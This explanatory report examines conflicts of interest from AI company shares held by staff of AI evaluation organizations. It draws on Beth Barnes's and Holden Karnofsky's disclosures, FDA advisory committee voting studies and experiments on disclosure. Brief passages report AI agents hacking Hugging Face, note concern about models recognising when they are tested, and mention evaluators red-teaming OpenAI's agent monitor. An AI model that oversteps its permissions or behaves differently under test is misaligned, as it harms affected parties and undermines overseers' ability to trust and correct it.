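# Equity holdings and conflict-of-interest disclosure by staff of AI evaluation organizations

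## What AI evaluators do and what counts as a financial interest

An evaluation of an advanced AI model tests what the model can do or how it behaves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes researchers giving a model a series of questions or scenarios and studying its responses. Some evaluations measure skill in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and some examine the company's own safety procedures. The simplest format is a multiple-choice exam, which NAAIMES (2026), a network of government testing institutes, lists alongside open-ended questions in its advice to new evaluators. Other evaluations take much more work. In October 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a California nonprofit) reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another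 nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run many of these tests themselves. They also invite third-party evaluators, which belong to neither the developer nor a government. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Many third-party evaluators are small nonprofits, among them METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which specializes in biology. Others are commercial, such as Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Governments have their own testing institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide.

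A bad result can cost a developer money and delay its work. If a model is very good at hacking, the company may have to train it to refuse such requests or postpone the release. Results also support or weaken the company's safety claims. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", and recommended deeper investigation of whether the model can tell when it is being tested. Results matter to regulators too. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, warned that if outsiders cannot verify safety claims, this could undermine the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

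An evaluator's financial interests matter because test results depend partly on the evaluator's judgment. UK AISI asks evaluators to decide, based on the purpose of the test, whether to measure the model's best possible performance or its expected performance in everyday use, and they may need to adjust prompts and settings to get it. If an evaluator stops trying early, the model will appear less dangerous. Evaluators also decide how much concern to express about the results and, when time is short, what to leave out of the assessment. SecureBio reported that it had cut the scope of its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model, for which it got four business days.

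### Shares, options and other stakes

Many of the people qualified to make those decisions have worked for the companies they now examine. A commentary in Fortune (2026) observed that most expertise in the safety of frontier models is held by people at the companies that develop them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on AI evaluations for the UK government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means that "their careers have crossed" with those of developers' staff. Developers commonly pay employees partly in shares, so a researcher who moves to an evaluator may still own some. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) identifies these holdings as a likely source of conflict, because people who leave an AI company usually must wait before they can sell their equity.

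In a hypothetical case, Ruth worked at a developer for four years and now leads the testing of its newest model at an evaluation nonprofit. She still owns 10,000 of the developer's shares, worth $200 each, or $2 million in total. If she reports that the model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the share price drops by 10% when the company delays the release, she loses $200,000, which might be a year's salary.

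A financial interest is anything a person owns or is owed whose value depends on how well a company does, so a deferred bonus can count as well as a share. Ruth's shares are a direct interest because she holds them herself. If she held them through something else, such as a fund, her interest would be indirect. Almost anyone with a pension has a small indirect interest in AI companies, because an ordinary index fund owns shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, and in Alphabet and Amazon, which own parts of Anthropic. If Ruth has $100,000 in a fund that keeps 5% of its money in Microsoft, and the OpenAI stake makes up a tenth of Microsoft's value, her indirect interest in OpenAI is $500, which is probably too little to sway her.

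Employers usually hand over equity in instalments, often over four years. An employee who leaves normally keeps the equity she has already earned, called vested equity, and loses the unvested rest. So a former employee like Ruth will mostly have vested shares. Someone on leave or seconded from a developer may have both kinds, and she also needs to stay on good terms with the company to receive the unvested part.

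An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its immediate value is the share's current price minus that fixed price. If Ruth had 10,000 options at $50 instead of her shares, they would be worth 10,000 × ($200 − $50), or $1.5 million. If the share price fell from $200 to $180, a share would lose 10% of its value, but her options would lose $200,000, or over 13%. The percentage loss is much larger for options with a fixed price close to the current share price, and a modest fall can reduce their immediate value to zero.

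Household members' holdings can also be a financial interest. Ruth could sell all her shares and still be married to an engineer at the developer who holds equity whose value depends on the release date. A rule that covers only assets in her own name would not cover her spouse's equity.

A prospective interest is one that a person does not have yet but has a concrete chance of getting, typically through a pending job offer. Koivula and Tlaie list later employment at the assessed company among the risks to independence, and compare it to regulators who move to firms they once oversaw. Nearly every evaluator could someday take such a job, so a workable rule has to be limited to actual offers and negotiations. A prospective interest can also arise without a job change. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying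 Goodfire, one of the firms now assessing it, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. If staff own shares in an evaluation firm, a bid like that gives them a reason to care what the developer thinks of them, even if none of them ever worked there.

### Funding, donors and friends

People use "conflict of interest" for several other things, and arguments about evaluators often slide from one to another.

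One financial interest is the evaluator's own funding. Anthropic pays directly for Faculty's evaluation work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies. A tester at Faculty may own no Anthropic shares and still work for a firm with a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic as a client. Free services from developers raise a milder version of the same concern. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations but accepts model access and computing credit from developers.

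Donors' investments are a more indirect financial interest. A nonprofit may take no money from any AI developer but depend on gifts from people who own a large stake in one. Some critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives fund its work, which could be true even with such links.

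Social ties are the hardest to regulate. Evaluators share offices, friends and sometimes homes with developers' staff, and may go easy on a friend's work even when no money is involved. A spouse is a social tie, and any shares the spouse holds in a developer are also a financial interest.

This report covers personal stakes, meaning what individual evaluators and their households own, are owed or have been offered. It discusses funding, donors and friendships only where a case makes no sense without them. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An evaluator can sell her shares, but she can't resolve a conflict that comes from her employer's grant or a friendship that way.

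### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and a ban

Suppose Ruth discloses her stake, meaning that she tells someone it exists. Her employer then states in the report that the lead author owns shares in the developer. Ruth still owns the shares and still runs the test. Readers can now discount her verdict, but they have to guess by how much, and they will guess less accurately if the report omits the amount. If she tells only her employer, readers won't know to discount her verdict, although the employer can act on what it knows.

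If Ruth recused herself, a colleague would take over the test and she would keep her $2 million. This can hurt a small organization, since Ruth may understand that developer's models better than anyone else on the staff. If she is the director, she also keeps some influence over the test, because the colleague still reports to her. And if she is recused only from that one company's models, she could still test its competitors' models. A harsh verdict on a rival might raise the value of her shares, so an effective recusal may have to cover much of the industry.

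Divestment means getting rid of the stake, usually by selling it. Once Ruth has sold her whole stake, a delayed release costs her nothing. But she still has friends at the company, and she may hope to return to work there or have a husband who holds equity in it. She also needs a buyer, and private developers restrict sales of their shares, so she may have to wait for a tender offer, an organized sale open for a limited time. Until she can sell, she needs one of the other responses.

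A ban on holding is a standing rule, unlike divestment, which a person does once. It forbids anyone in a given role to own or buy shares in the companies concerned, regardless of the amount or the person's honesty. Ruth would have had to sell before taking the job. The rule must define a covered person, someone whose holdings count because of her role or her place in the chain of command, and must specify how it treats spouses and funds. Financial auditors work under rules of this type. A ban avoids arguments about whether $2 million has affected Ruth's judgment, but it excludes candidates who cannot sell, and it does not by itself cover job offers. Many regimes soften the ban with a waiver, which is official permission to work on a matter despite an interest in it, but this reopens the question of whether the interest affects the person's judgment.

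### The promises of autumn 2026

Few people outside the field asked these questions until the late summer of 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described evaluation as having been a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry two months earlier. A series of incidents and resignations followed. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026).

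On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. He immediately committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to its systems, according to his post, quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). The evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. At the end of the month executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

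Much therefore came to depend on the word "independent", which no law defined. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Regulators choose the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which worries experts cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Employee-level access also makes evaluators' personal shareholdings more awkward. The developers may soon sell shares to the public, and an evaluator who owned some would know things about their value that an outside buyer does not.

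The first attempts to define independence mostly dealt with organizations rather than their staff. On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators be free of ownership or control by frontier AI companies, do no other significant business with them, and accept no reward that depends on the findings. An evaluator could meet all of those conditions even if many of its employees owned shares in the companies. OpenAI said that month that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts, and ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department, asks evaluators to signal potential ones, but neither calls for more than disclosure.

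OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi welcomes them but argues that short, narrowly scoped pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. Anthropic had admitted six METR employees in October and published criteria for its evaluators at the same time. These criteria go further on shares than the September letter. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* report, in similar terms, that evaluators must have no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Neither article makes clear whether the condition applies to the evaluation organization, each person it sends, or both. Someone in Ruth's position could keep $2 million in shares if it applies only to the organization, but would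 have to sell them if it applies to individuals.

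## Two public disclosures of AI company shares, by Beth Barnes and Holden Karnofsky

Beth Barnes and Holden Karnofsky have both publicly disclosed their own or a spouse's shares in AI developers. Barnes, the founder of METR, used to work at OpenAI and sold her equity in it. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked on AI safety standards while his wife was president of Anthropic, and she did not plan to sell all her shares. They disclosed much of this in forum comments, in reply to questions or complaints.

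### Barnes's sale and pledge

Barnes helped develop safety targets at OpenAI and checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release, according to *Beth Barnes*, her METR staff biography. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, she wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity "last year" "to minimize real or perceived CoI [conflict of interest] with METR's work". She was replying to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from 30 May 2024 in which aysja (2024) asked former employees to say whether they were free to criticize the company. She almost certainly wrote the comment in 2024 and sold the equity in 2023, because Garrett Baker's *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence are NOT*, a prediction market about what would come to light by the end of 2024, quotes her comment.

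The timing of the sale matters because Barnes's team, then called ARC Evals and part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. If she sold after the release, she had a stake in the model's success throughout the tests. If she sold earlier in 2023, she may still have had one when the tests began. Barnes gives no month for the sale and does not mention GPT-4. She also doesn't say whether she disclosed the equity at the time. OpenAI must have known about it, having issued it, but people reading the test results may not have.

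Barnes writes that she would have sold her OpenAI equity sooner, but that opportunities to sell came only intermittently. OpenAI did not let her donate the equity, give it to another employee or put it in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor later recommends grants. Instead, in September 2021, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. She did not sell until at least 15 months later.

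The pledge cut her personal share of any gain or loss to a fifth. It probably did less to stop her caring about the share price, since donors usually want their chosen charities to get more money. One commenter under aysja's post suggested that the main reason to want money was to spend it on improving the long-term future, for instance by funding AI safety work. Someone who thinks that way may value a dollar for the charity about as much as a dollar of her own. A binding pledge is still better than a stated intention, because the donor can't withdraw it when the price goes up.

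Readers have only Barnes's word for the sale, and she gives no amount. She seems unlikely to have invented it, since OpenAI could have contradicted her. She mentions no rule that required her to sell (METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy for its staff).

### How employees hold and sell equity in private developers

OpenAI's employees in those years held profit participation units, which gave them a contractual claim on future profits but no ownership of the company. Many employees received more of their pay in units than in salary. Units created much the same conflict as shares, since their price also depended on how well people expected the company to do. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public mission alongside profit, and moved to ordinary stock. Anthropic also pays its staff partly in equity.

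At most technology companies, equity begins to vest only after a minimum period called a "cliff", often a year. One commenter under aysja's post left OpenAI before reaching the cliff and so never had vested equity. An evaluator who worked only briefly at an AI developer may therefore have no shares from that job to sell.

Holders of vested equity often have to wait for a tender offer to sell, because private companies usually write transfer limits into their equity agreements. The company typically finds investors to buy the shares, or buys them itself, and sets a price. It also decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. The offer closes after a few weeks, and anyone who missed it or was ineligible has to wait for another. Holders of OpenAI's units could sell them only in tender offers that the company hosted.

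This puts an evaluator who wants to sell in an awkward position, because she needs the cooperation of the company she is testing. If it leaves her out of a tender offer, she keeps her shares and still has a conflict of interest. Selling can also mean a large tax bill, which US government employees who must divest can often defer.

Donating shares is sometimes easier than it was for Barnes. Anthropic has offered to match employees' gifts of equity, three to one on up to half the holdings of relatively early employees and one to one on up to a quarter for later ones. A match makes donating more attractive, but it also multiplies what the donor's charities gain if the share price rises, at least until the gift is complete.

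### OpenAI's power to cancel leavers' equity

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity. A separation letter that Vox obtained gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their units. According to aysja, OpenAI threatened either to take the equity back or to make it unsellable. There is little practical difference between the two for someone who needs a tender offer to sell their units.

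A cancellation clause was a more serious threat to an evaluator than an ordinary fall in the share price. Ruth, the hypothetical evaluator with $2 million in shares, could lose her whole stake if the company decided that her report disparaged it, even if the price never moved. Aysja estimated that over 500 people may have signed such agreements, and was alarmed that the list of former staff included people in senior positions at Apollo Research and at the British and American government institutes. The post asked anyone not bound by such an agreement to say so publicly.

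Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that "Vested equity is vested equity" alongside Piper's report. Vox then obtained company documents with his signature, which made it harder to believe he had not known. OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It also released them from the promise not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual. In the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper said she was quite confident the company had released most people, though few had confirmed it in public.

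Barnes had signed the agreement, but she does not recall fear of a financial penalty affecting any of her decisions, and is "pretty sure" it never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity back. She thinks other pressures do more to keep researchers from criticizing developers: confidentiality agreements, the wish to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners, and the risk of informal retaliation, such as a developer collaborating less or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. If she is right, selling shares removes only one of the weaker pressures on an evaluator. However, this is one person's account of her own motives, and she had pledged most of her equity and then sold it, so she had less to lose than most.

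Others in the discussion thought equity mattered more. One pointed out that a company has fewer ways to retaliate against someone who sold her equity before taking an evaluation or policy job. Another, who disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI, noted that several of the jobs on aysja's list already required people to give up or donate their equity in developers.

Anthropic seems not to have used vested equity to keep employees from criticizing it. In *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Habryka was confident that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money for a secret promise never to speak badly of it, but knew of no case where it had withheld vested equity. An Anthropic co-founder replied that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity.

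### Karnofsky and his wife's shares

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, had equity in Anthropic, which she co-founded, and in OpenAI, where she had worked earlier. In February 2023, he announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he would spend at least three months working directly on AI safety. He planned to start with safety standards, under which developers would not build or deploy systems that regular evaluations had found too dangerous. He hoped to help ARC, where Barnes's team worked, write standards that the main developers would accept. Strict standards could have delayed the products of both companies in which his household had a stake, though he was not testing models himself.

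The next day a commenter, Ofer, asked how Karnofsky would handle the conflict. Ofer noted that OpenAI had promoted Amodei to vice-president after Karnofsky joined its board, and that Open Philanthropy, under Karnofsky's leadership, had mostly stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in 2017. Ofer also doubted the project itself, arguing that to avoid government rules, companies can adopt self-regulation that mainly looks helpful, and that a person with a conflict may go along with this through unconscious bias and self-deception. Another commenter asked how much of the equity was legally pledged to charity.

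Karnofsky answered in March. His wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity, though not in a legally binding way, and none of her OpenAI equity. He regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if he wasn't sure the other person knew. He said he might limit himself to advice without formal powers, or even decide that he could not work on standards at all. He added that much of the advice on standards would come from developers' own employees, whose conflict was more direct than his, and that this could not be a reason to exclude them. That's fair, but people discount what a company's employee says about rules for that company, while someone from a philanthropic foundation looks more neutral and so has more need to disclose a conflict.

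On another occasion, Karnofsky edited a post to say explicitly that his wife held equity in Anthropic. He had expected readers to assume that she owned a significant amount. He did not plan to give the exact amount and didn't think readers needed it. He also said that he hadn't meant to deny that the conflict affected his views. One forum user asked how much of Anthropic Amodei and her brother owned, and wrote that the prospect of billions would certainly affect the user's own reasoning. A moderator warned the user for sarcasm.

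In April 2024, Karnofsky (2024) announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving his job at Open Philanthropy for the Washington think tank, where he would write about dangerous AI capabilities and how to detect them early. He gave his marriage as one reason to end any confusion over his role in grants, though he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board. The commenter Adam Scholl found the conflict of interest more alarming in someone who might influence national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people in the world who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether Karnofsky was trying to turn the equity into cash.

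Karnofsky replied that his wife had no plans to sell all of the equity, and gave three reasons. The decision was hers. The equity carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of it could affect how the company was governed. A sale would also not make much difference to his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president.

Karnofsky could not sell his wife's shares, and an employer could not order her to, but it could keep him away from work that affects them. The point about voting rights applies only to Anthropic, so it does not explain why she kept OpenAI units, which gave her no ownership of the company and which she had not pledged to charity. She too, however, would have needed a tender offer to sell them. His third reason is partly right, since her salary, career and reputation would still depend on Anthropic after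 a sale. But a founder's shares are probably worth far more than her salary, so selling them would remove most of the money at stake. If no sale could resolve the conflict, that is an argument for recusal, which he had considered the year before.

As further reassurance, he noted that he had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that he believed nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect. He didn't expect everyone to accept this. One reason for doubt, suggested by Ofer's earlier objection, is that voluntary standards could make developers more valuable by heading off stricter laws.

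Karnofsky's profile page at the Carnegie Endowment, *Holden Karnofsky*, states that he is married to Anthropic's president and has "financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI via his spouse". This disclosure is easier to find than a forum comment, but it gives no amount either. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*.

### How the size of a stake changes the incentive

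The following figures are invented and are not estimates of what Barnes or Karnofsky's wife owned. Suppose Ruth earns $200,000 a year, has a $2 million stake in the developer, and has a finding that would lower the developer's value by 5%. She would lose 5% of $2 million, which is $100,000, or half a year's salary. If a reassuring finding raised the developer's value by 5%, she would gain the same amount. The table repeats the calculation for other holders with the same salary.

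| Invented case | Stake | Gain or loss at 5% | Equivalent in salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee with few shares | $200,000 | $10,000 | Under 3 weeks |
| Ruth | $2 million | $100,000 | 6 months |
| Ruth, after pledging 80% to charity | $400,000 | $20,000 | About 5 weeks |
| Evaluator married to a founder | $1 billion | $50 million | 250 years |
| The same couple, after pledging 80% | $200 million | $10 million | 50 years |

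An 80% pledge makes Ruth's personal stake fairly modest, but the founder's spouse still stands to lose 50 years' salary. Amounts belong in a disclosure because "holds equity in the developer" would be accurate for every row without showing these differences.

The table probably overstates the incentive in most evaluations, because few findings will move a developer's value by 5%, and the evaluator's choices only partly determine the finding. If Ruth thinks softer wording has a one in ten chance of preventing the fall, that wording is worth $10,000 to her on average. Also, a private company's share price usually changes only in a funding round or tender offer. A two-week delay might no longer affect the price by then, but a finding that leads to lasting restrictions would still lower it.

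Selling the developer's shares does not necessarily reduce a person's exposure to AI. Public AI stocks may have returned as much as developer equity, so Ruth might give up little by selling her $2 million stake and buying shares in listed chip makers and cloud companies instead. If her finding then led to rules that slowed the whole industry, and her new shares fell 5%, she would lose $100,000. Under a rule that covered only the company being tested, she would count as having no conflict.

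The two holdings would bias her in slightly different ways. With chip shares, she has little reason to protect one developer from criticism, especially if its customers would move to a rival that buys the same chips, but she does have a reason to avoid conclusions that would slow down all developers. A rule meant to prevent such bias would have to cover shares in competitors and major suppliers, and probably funds that invest mainly in AI. It would also need an exception for ordinary index funds.

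### What a stock-market listing would change

Anthropic and OpenAI were both private when Barnes and Karnofsky made these disclosures, but either may soon list its shares on a stock exchange. The main change for an evaluator would be that she could sell through a broker on any trading day, at a published price, without the developer's help. This would largely remove the difficulty Barnes had in finding a chance to sell, which is the best excuse for keeping shares.

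The problem would not disappear on the day of the listing, because existing shareholders usually agree not to sell during a lock-up period, commonly about 180 days. During those months Ruth could see the value of her shares change daily, perhaps in response to her own published findings, but she could not sell them. Recusal would be the obvious answer until the lock-up ended.

A US listing would probably also reveal how much Karnofsky's wife owns, because companies that sell shares to the public must report the holdings of their directors and top executives. That requirement doesn't cover former engineers like Ruth, so her employer would still have to ask her what she owns.

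Easier trading also makes it easier to profit from confidential test results. Suppose Ruth learns on Monday that a model has failed a safety test and that the developer will announce a delay on Friday. She sells her 10,000 shares on Tuesday at $200 each. When the price falls to $190, she has avoided a $100,000 loss at the buyers' expense. US law generally forbids trading on important confidential information that a person has a duty to protect. This applies to private shares too, but their holders have far fewer chances to trade on such information.

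An evaluator who is ordered to divest after seeing test results may look as if she is trading on them, even if she is only following her employer's policy. The safest course is to sell before getting access to the developer's systems. If she can't, she could commit to a fixed schedule of sales, which US rules recognize as a defense if she set it up before she had the information.

Test results can also be valuable to people who own no shares in the developer. An evaluator who knows that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at hacking might guess which cybersecurity companies' shares will rise or fall when the public finds out. Evaluators with employee-level access would therefore also need limits on trading other companies' shares, even if they had never worked for a developer.

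## Evidence from drug advisory committees and experiments on disclosure

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares AI evaluators' shareholdings with their findings. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, say that researchers still need to work out how conflicts of interest affect evaluators' judgments.

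Such a study would currently be hard to do. A researcher would have to know what each evaluator owns, and would need evaluators with and without shares to judge the same model on the same evidence. Few evaluators publish their holdings, and teams normally issue a joint report that doesn't show who argued for what. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed checklist for documenting evaluations, includes questions about auditors' financial interests and whether they disclosed them publicly. If evaluators routinely filled it in, researchers would at least have the information on holdings.

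The closest substitute for direct evidence on AI evaluators comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. Panel members hear the same evidence, declare their financial ties beforehand and vote on the record, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without ties. In laboratory experiments, researchers assign conflicts of interest at random, so they can test whether a conflict causes a difference in judgment, which voting records alone cannot establish.

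### Votes on FDA advisory committees

In 2005 an FDA panel reviewed three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the members who had conflicts, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, looked at all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal. To study voting, they took one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about a specific product.

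Members with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without one (relative risk 1.10, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). Members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, apparently against their own financial interest. Members with ties to the maker itself, called the sponsor, were 26% less likely to vote for it, but this estimate comes from only 11 meetings and is too imprecise to support a conclusion (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.39).

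Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may reflect a generally favorable attitude to the industry. They also note that the FDA may have screened out the worst conflicts with sponsors before the meetings. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favorable to the drug at 31 of 43 meetings but would not have reversed any result.

The FDA objected to treating every vote for a drug as a vote for the industry's interests, and paid a consultancy to extend the analysis. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) applied the same methods to 172 meetings between 2001 and early 2008. The relative risks were 0.85 for sponsor ties and 1.13 for competitor ties, neither statistically significant. In a separate test, members with competitor ties again voted for the product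 more often than expected (95 favorable votes, compared with 82.5 if they had voted like their colleagues). Removing members with conflicts would have changed 7 of 139 outcomes, six of them by creating or breaking a tie. The seventh change would have turned a 9–6 vote for giving the FluMist vaccine to young children into a vote against it.

Both of these studies counted members with ties to the sponsor and a competitor in both groups. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated these members out and analyzed a much larger set of 15,739 votes, cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor (p = 0.03). For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.48).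 For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds ratio was 4.97.

An odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. If a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting yes, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.49 gives a chance of about 60%, and multiplying them by 4.97 gives about 83%. The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) reports similar probabilities from the study: 52% for members overall, 63% for those with ties only to the sponsor, and 84% for those on the sponsor's advisory boards.

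I trust Pham-Kanter's result on sponsor ties more than the two earlier ones because its sample was larger and its groups were cleaner. But Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. The link between conflicts and support for a drug was much stronger among members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favorable testimony, although companies can choose to pay travel costs for speakers who already like the drug.

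Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports on research arguing that conflicts rarely affect the final result. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's finding, because one biased vote on a panel of a dozen people usually doesn't change the outcome. An AI evaluation may have a single lead author and no vote, so a bias too small to change an FDA panel's decision could still change the evaluation's conclusion.

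### Shares compared with consulting and research money

Most of these figures combine several kinds of tie. In Pham-Kanter's data, 34% of the reported conflicts were consulting, 25% were ownership, 19% were paid speaking, and 13% were grants or contracts to a member's employer. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) lists three kinds of tie that were associated with more votes for the sponsor when members had ties only to that company: owning part of it, sitting on its advisory board or steering committee, and speaking for it for a fee. The list does not include research grants or consulting, the most common tie.

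Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, that advisory-board seats and ownership had the strongest links to biased voting. At a later conference, she said that the chance of a favorable vote rose from 50% to 85% for a member who advised the sponsor or held a financial or ownership stake in it, according to the medical news site AJMC. That is almost the same as the advisory-board figure, so it can't be taken as the effect of shares alone. Share ownership was among the worse kinds of tie, and its effect was probably between the average for all exclusive ties and the much larger effect for advisory boards.

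This evidence doesn't prove that the shares caused the votes. A doctor may buy a company's stock because she thinks its drug works, and the company may invite her onto its advisory board for the same reason. In either case, she would have voted yes without the money. An AI evaluator whom a developer paid in shares didn't buy them as a bet on its product, but she did choose to work there, and people who think a developer is reckless are less likely to join it.

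The financial stakes were also small. The FDA automatically excluded members with more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company, according to Lurie and colleagues. Of the 246 investments that Ackerley and colleagues recorded, nearly two thirds were worth $25,000 or less, and only two were known to exceed $100,000. The FDA would have excluded Ruth, the hypothetical evaluator with $2 million in a developer's shares, so she would not have appeared in this data. If larger stakes cause more bias, the FDA studies understate the problem for someone like her.

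The FDA still filters its panels this way. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted 15 recusals and one financial waiver across 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. The votes therefore show how people behave after an agency has removed those with the most to gain, not how an unscreened panel would behave. An evaluator with no rules on shares is closer to an unscreened panel.

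I doubt that Pham-Kanter's finding about multiple ties carries over to people who own shares in several AI developers. She suggested that experts with many ties may depend less on any one company, or may be more expert or more skeptical. A drug panel considers one product, and a vote that helps its sponsor may hurt the competitors. An evaluator with shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic also has a fairly balanced incentive when comparing their models, but both holdings give her a reason to play down a finding that could slow the whole industry.

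Someone who owns shares only in a rival of the company she is testing has the opposite incentive, to be too harsh. The FDA data show little evidence of this. Members with competitor ties did not vote against the sponsor's drug more than others did, and in the two earlier studies they seemed to favor it. Still, letting Ruth test only competitors' models because of this finding would be rash, since her stake would be much larger than the committee members' and there are far fewer leading AI developers than drug companies.

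### Experiments on disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The best-known experiment on whether disclosure works used jars of coins.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had volunteers guess how much money was in each of several jars. The guessers saw the jars briefly and from a distance, and were paid for accuracy. Before guessing, they received advice from another volunteer who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high and so had a reason to exaggerate. Only some of the guessers whose advisers had this conflict knew about it.

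Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $20 when the conflict was secret and about $24 when the guesser knew about it, so disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but the additional discount was less than the $4 that disclosure had added. They guessed less accurately and earned less money than guessers who didn't know about the conflict, while their advisers earned more.

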